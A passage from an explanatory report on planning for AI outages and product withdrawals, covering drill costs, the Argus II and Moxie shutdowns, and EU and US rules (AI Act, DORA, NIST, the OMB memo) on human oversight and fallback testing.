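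This is slower than simply switching the system back on, and it takes up the time of staff who may have been working by hand for days. But the alternative is to trust a system just after it has failed. Slater-Robins (2026), in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, says businesses now have to decide when a recovered AI system is fit to return and how to deal with parts they cannot restore themselves. A company can restore its own database from a backup, but it has to accept a supplier's model as provided.

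The advisory period needs to be longer when the errors that matter are rarer. If staff check 300 recommendations and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level (roughly 3 divided by the number checked). Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks with no serious error. The clinic would reach that number in five days, while a plant that changes its settings twice an hour would need two months. Testing the tool on old cases with known answers can shorten the wait. If the clinic keeps 3,000 past messages labelled with the correct urgency, it can run them through the tool in an afternoon, though this won't test how the tool handles anything that has changed since.

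### What drills cost

Drills take time, and some carry risks. Suppose a plant has 60 operators in five crews, and every year each operator spends four hours on a simulator and each crew runs the plant for four hours without AI. At £50 an hour, the simulator time costs £12,000. If the AI adds £1,000 an hour to the plant's output, the 20 hours without it cost another £20,000. If the plant can expect to lose its AI for days once every four years, the drills have to save £128,000 per outage to break even. That is not much compared with the cost of an idle chemical plant, but it may be too much for an office where the only result of an outage is late paperwork. These numbers are invented, and an organisation would need its own.

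Easier forms of practice leave more untested. A tabletop exercise takes an afternoon and can show that nobody knows who may declare an emergency, but not whether people can still do the work without the AI. A four-hour drill tests that, but not how tired they would be on the third day of an outage. Switching off a hospital's AI tool for practice could also harm a patient, and that risk would be hard to justify if the tool seldom fails.

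Planned maintenance avoids some of these problems because the system will be off anyway. Staff can use the full downtime procedure and time themselves, with extra people on hand. The Swedish departments got 44 hours of such practice just before the real breakdown. However, they had known the maintenance date for over a month, and a department that always practises on quiet, well-staffed days will overestimate how well it would cope with a real outage. No study described here compares hospitals that drill often with hospitals that don't, so choosing how many drills to run is a matter of judgement.

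### When the product does not come back

Downtime procedures are designed for temporary outages. If service never returns, the user needs a replacement or a way to keep the old product running.

The Argus II was a retinal implant made by Second Sight, a Californian company, for people who had gone blind from an inherited eye disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processor worn on the body, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina so that the user saw patches of light. Its users depended on Second Sight as completely as users of an AI product depend on its maker, although the implant was not an AI product in today's sense. More than 350 people had received one when Second Sight dropped the product in 2019. The company laid off most of its staff the following year.

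In 2022 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported how this affected users. One learned of the layoffs only when he phoned a member of staff. When he later needed an MRI scan, his doctors could not find out from the company whether it was safe with the implant. Another user broke his processor and had to seek a replacement from doctors and other patients. Many implants kept working after the company stopped, but with nobody to supply parts or information, a single fault could make any of them useless, and removing one requires another operation.

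Moxie, a robot companion for children that sold for about $800, failed much faster. Its maker, Embodied, had to pay for the cloud-based language models that Moxie used for conversation. In December 2024 the company announced that a funding round had fallen through and that the robots would soon stop working. It supplied a letter to help parents explain the loss to young children.

Embodied then released OpenMoxie, free software that lets an owner's home computer do the job of the company's servers. Owners had to update the robot before the old servers shut down. They also needed some technical skill and their own paid access to OpenAI's models, so the robots still depended on a cloud company.

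A working product from a healthy company can disappear too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as the legal website Lawfare recounted that October. The models came back 19 days later, on 1 July, after an absence about six times as long as the proposed 72-hour test. For a business that relied on them, this was much like a long outage, except that engineers couldn't fix it and nobody could say when it would end.

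Five remedies are available, and each leaves the user dependent on something else:

| Remedy | What the user keeps | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Local operation | Whatever functions run on the device itself | Working hardware and spare parts |
| Released code | The chance for others to run and repair the product | People with the skill and time, and any outside services it uses |
| Exportable data | Records, settings and history | Another product that can read them |
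| Notice period | Time to find a replacement | A supplier with the money and legal freedom to keep going |
| Second supplier | The task, done by a different product | A replacement that exists and that the same cause has not removed |

Local operation protects users best when a company fails overnight, because they don't have to do anything before the shutdown. Eight Sleep's Bluetooth mode would keep a bed adjustable even if the company closed. Local operation would not have fixed a broken Argus processor, because users needed parts, drawings and someone allowed to make the parts. It is also difficult for products like Moxie, because a model small enough to run inside an $800 robot in 2024 would have made a much duller companion.

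Moxie's maker released its code late, when the company was already closing and its engineers were about to leave. A buyer can ask for more at the time of purchase, when the seller still wants the sale. For example, the buyer can ask for escrow, in which the company deposits its code and instructions with a third party, who releases them if the company goes out of business. An implant maker could deposit technical drawings, safety information for scans, and money for a few years of support. This would make the product more expensive, and it would seem wasteful to buyers whose supplier survived.

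Advance notice of a withdrawal is the cheapest remedy but the least reliable, since a bankrupt company cannot pay for servers and a company under a government order may be unable to delay. Notice works when a healthy supplier routinely replaces an old model with a new one. Even then, a business has to use the notice period to run old cases through the new model and correct its instructions, because instructions written for one model may give worse results with another.

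Exportable data makes that possible. The clinic from the start of this section would want its messages, the urgency the tool assigned to each, and the nurses' corrections. It could use these to test a new tool or train a new nurse. A file of everything a child told Moxie would be less useful, and parents might prefer to have it deleted.

For a business, a second supplier would have been the best protection against the June order, and it would have helped some customers during the overlapping outages of 3 September. It would not help someone with an implant. A common-cause failure could also disable both suppliers. According to Lawfare, OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, so a customer with two American suppliers could lose access to the newest models from both. An older model, or one running on the customer's own computers, would be less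 exposed. It would probably do the work less well, but a business that has tested it in advance will know how much worse it is.

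## What laws and standards require of a fallback plan

Most organisations have never rehearsed losing an AI system. Whether they must do so depends on where they are and what they do. Several laws and standards cover parts of a fallback plan, but they bind different people, and the most detailed one does not apply yet.

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. Others are safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Most chatbots and coding agents are in neither group.

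The European Commission publishes the amended text article by article. Article 14, on human oversight, binds providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its limits and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
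- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state

The article sets no time limit, so a provider could supply a stop button that works instantly without showing that anyone would press it in time. Reversing an output also does not undo its effects. A bank can reverse its wrongful refusal of a loan, but the applicant may already have lost the house.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph can make the same mistake, so the second check may add less protection than it seems to.

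Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it leaves fallback plans optional. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a provider that makes its system resilient in another way needs no backup. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a section on redundancy and backup plans in its robustness guide.

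Article 26 binds deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

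The duty to suspend is workable only if the deployer can manage without the system, but Article 26 does not require deployers to have another way of working ready, or to have tried it. A hospital whose staff have forgotten how to sort scans by hand would have to either break the law by continuing to use the system or work badly without it. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

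### When the AI Act's duties start

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. Six days before the first date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025. The omnibus left Articles 14, 15 and 26 as they were, but it changed which systems they reach:

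- **Older systems.** The rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A hiring tool sold in November 2027 could stay outside them for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- **Machinery.** AI in machinery, which includes many robots, moves to a part of Annex I where Articles 14, 15 and 26 do not apply directly. Road vehicles were already there, and their own rules cover handover to a driver.
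- **Other products.** By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection. It can then limit duties under the AI Act, including those on oversight and robustness.

Providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Under the omnibus, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An employer can therefore comply by running a course, even if no one could work without the AI afterwards.

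### Banks have to rehearse

EU financial firms face a firmer duty under *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, which has applied since January 2025. According to EUR-Lex's summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, it requires banks, insurers, investment firms and others to withstand, respond to and recover from disruption to their computer systems. A bank that runs a critical function on an AI system has to include that system in its plans, even though DORA was not written for AI.

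Article 11 of DORA, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year and after any substantive change to a system that supports a critical function. Under a supplementary regulation, a plan must state the conditions for activating and deactivating it, as the clinic's downtime procedure does, according to Springlex's *Article 26 ICT response and recovery plans* (2024). Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans*, from the same regulation, requires tests to challenge the assumptions behind the plan and include procedures to verify that staff, suppliers and systems can respond adequately.

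Smaller firms under a simplified regime must also test every year, and the tests must show that the firms can keep going until critical operations return (Article 40 in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*).

DORA's tests are better suited to detecting lost services than silent failures. A bank can pass by rehearsing a switch to a second data centre, even if the credit model running at both sites wrongly refuses one applicant in twenty. The AI Act covers credit scoring, but it treats a bank as having met its duty to monitor the system if the bank follows the internal governance rules in financial services law.

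### What US rules ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary and mainly lists outcomes that organisations should aim for. One is that an organisation has mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and that people understand who is responsible for doing so. Another, quoted by the compliance publisher The Art of Service, is that a system "can fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond its knowledge limits. Organisations should also define, assess and document how proficient their operators are. The framework sets no threshold for meeting these outcomes and no deadline for switching a system off.

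Federal agencies have binding instructions from the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memo gave agencies until April 2026 to document that they had put these practices in place:

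- Operators need periodic training and assessment in how to interpret and act on the AI's output.
- The AI needs an appropriate fail-safe "when practicable" and consistent with the agency's existing practices.
- People affected by a decision need access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal.
- The agency needs a plan to stop using the AI if it performs badly, and must safely discontinue any use that does not comply.

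An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to recertify each waiver every year, and the agency publishes a summary. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the practices to them where practicable.

The memo replaced one from 2024 that also let people opt out of some AI decisions and have a human decide instead, where practicable. The new rules give people a right to human help mainly after the decision, so if an AI system wrongly stops someone's benefits, their rent may be due before a human reviews the case.

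These requirements also depend on which uses of AI count as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally does not count as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, so the AI's output is not its principal basis. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer guidance but objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without making the decision.

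The experiments on automation bias support that objection. In the Berlin life-support study, most of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The agency's exemption depends on the review being real, but a record of a review does not show that the reviewer would have caught a mistake. The minimum practices, which include operator assessment, could test this, but the exemption removes the duty to apply them.

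### Medical devices

Medical device law requires makers to plan for some failures in use. The EU's 2017 regulation requires makers of devices containing software to take appropriate steps to reduce the risk from a single fault. US rules are more specific for pumps, including insulin pumps, that take commands from separate dosing software. These pumps must keep treatment safe when the connection drops, for example by returning to a preset dose.

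The US Food and Drug Administration also advises makers of many devices to test them with users. It recommends that at least 15 people from each user group try the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, which can include responding to an alarm. The advice is not binding, but it calls for measuring what people do, which most AI rules do not.

### Finding the failures to plan for

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of a high-risk system, but it prescribes no method. Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part of a system could fail and trace the causes and effects. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, apply the idea to each exchange between a person and an AI system:

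1. Draw a diagram of the work, with one lane for the person and one for the machine. Each of them observes, orients (makes sense of what they have observed), decides and acts.
2. Mark every point where information or control passes between the lanes.
3. Go through a general list of failures for each of these exchanges.
4. Rewrite the failures that apply in terms of the actual job.
5. Trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

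The general list comes from examining the person's intent and the machine's behaviour in an exchange. The analyst first asks whether the person will use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The questions about the machine are how often its output is acceptable, whether its mistakes follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same output. The analyst also asks whether a small change in the input changes the output a lot, how the system handles uncertainty, and whether it degrades gracefully near the limits of its design conditions.

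Larwood and colleagues examine a hypothetical air traffic control system. When an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, an AI system recommends its place in the queue, and the controller can accept the recommendation or use their own plan. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner.

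The exchange they examine is the moment when the recommendation appears on the controller's screen. They find three failures: the recommended order keeps changing, the controller cannot understand it, or understanding it takes too long. A controller who meets these repeatedly may start ignoring the system, or may accept its recommendations without understanding them. The controller would notice all three, so a planner also needs to ask about accuracy, which adds a silent failure. A planner can then extend the analysis into a fallback plan:

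| Failure | Possible cause | What the controller may do | What the plan could include |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order keeps changing | Small changes in the input | Stop looking at it | Keep the old order unless the new one saves a set amount of time |
| The controller cannot understand it | A situation at the edge of the design conditions | Accept or ignore it blindly | A warning near that edge, and practice in ordering aircraft by hand |
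| It takes too long to understand | Too much detail on the screen | Lose time while aircraft wait | A time limit, after which the controller uses their own plan |
| It looks reasonable but is wrong | Missing information about fuel | Accept it | A separate check that aircraft in an emergency come first |

The first row shows why tracing the cause matters. Suppose two aircraft are 480 and 490 seconds from landing, and each estimate can shift by 15 seconds with every update. Their order could change several times a minute even though nothing important has happened. A rule that keeps the existing order unless a new one saves a minute, with an exception for emergencies, would help, but training controllers to read the screen faster would not.

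Engineers often rank failures by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. With invented scores, the changing order might get 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 and the reasonable but wrong one 9 × 2 × 9 = 162, so the silent failure ranks higher even though it is rare. The scores are rough judgements, so 162 does not mean nearly three times the risk, but the ranking can stop a team from spending all its time on the failures that annoy people most.

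Larwood and colleagues did not test whether their method finds more failures than an ordinary safety review. The method also starts from a diagram of how designers expect people to do the work. Suchman's photocopier users departed from that kind of plan within minutes, so analysts should watch controllers at work before drawing the diagram.

### Does anyone have to prove that people can recover?

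The instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Nearest it comes to requiring proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Tests of the system against set measures |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use those systems | Same dates | Overseers with competence and training |
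| DORA | EU financial firms | Applies now | Yearly tests that cover staff as well as systems |
| NIST framework | Nobody | Voluntary | Assessment of operators' proficiency |
| US budget office memo | Federal agencies | Applies now | Periodic assessment of operators |
| US medical device guidance | Nobody | Advisory | Tests with at least 15 users from each group |

Of these, only DORA both imposes a binding duty and requires regular tests of whether staff can respond, but it sets no general standard for how quickly or accurately they must work by hand. The US memo requires agencies to assess operators on using the AI's output, but not on doing the job without it.

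The AI Act may implicitly require providers to test high-risk systems with human overseers. Under Article 9, providers must test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures and thresholds defined beforehand, to ensure that it meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. A regulator could argue that testing this requires watching people try to do it. A provider could answer that the duty is to test the system, and that a working stop button and a clear manual are enough.

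Technical standards will probably settle much of this, because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. A draft on human oversight from the German standards institute DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on reaction time, overload, reversing outputs and moving to a safe state. It also has one on testing for automation bias, which would be hard to do without human participants. Public comment on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. If this stage goes well, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) allow AI Act standards to skip the usual final vote and leave the comments for the next version, so a weakness pointed out in October could remain in the first edition.

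### Should the law require it?

The case for leaving this to operators is that they know their own work. A rule broad enough for a bank, a hospital and a school would either be vague or require drills that don't suit some of them. Drills are also costly and sometimes risky, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure a good takeover, even for drivers. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), compliance tests can be expected to range from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. Given the choice, many companies would pick the checklist, and a legal duty could then produce paperwork without making anyone better prepared.

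A few successful drills are also weak evidence of a high success rate. If all five of a plant's crews pass, the true success rate could still be as low as 55%, because five crews with that rate would all pass about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, fifteen successes out of fifteen would rule out rates below about 82%. As with checking a recovered AI, ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 attempts without a failure, and few organisations could run that many drills.

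The first argument for a legal duty is that the people harmed by a failure, such as a patient, a loan applicant or the driver behind a stopped robotaxi, did not choose the fallback plan and cannot inspect it. Operators also save money every year they skip rehearsals and may never have a serious failure, so even well-meaning ones tend to skip them. The Swedish health service turned down a full-scale test for lack of resources before its records system broke down. A drill can be useful without proving a 99% success rate, because one failed attempt is enough to show that a phone number is wrong or that nobody on the night shift knows the manual method.

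Other industries already have such duties. Since 2019, US rules have required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings, the situation that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle. Most users of AI lack an airline's simulators and licensed staff, but a clinic could rehearse by timing its staff as they work through old messages.

DORA avoids most of the objections because it requires a test every year but lets each firm design one that suits its work. The same duty would make sense for high-risk AI wherever a failure can seriously harm outsiders and people are supposed to take over. The operator would choose the drill, record how long recovery took and how many errors people made, and show the results to the regulator. Where people cannot take over, as with large-scale fraud checks, the operator should have to test the automatic fallback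 instead.
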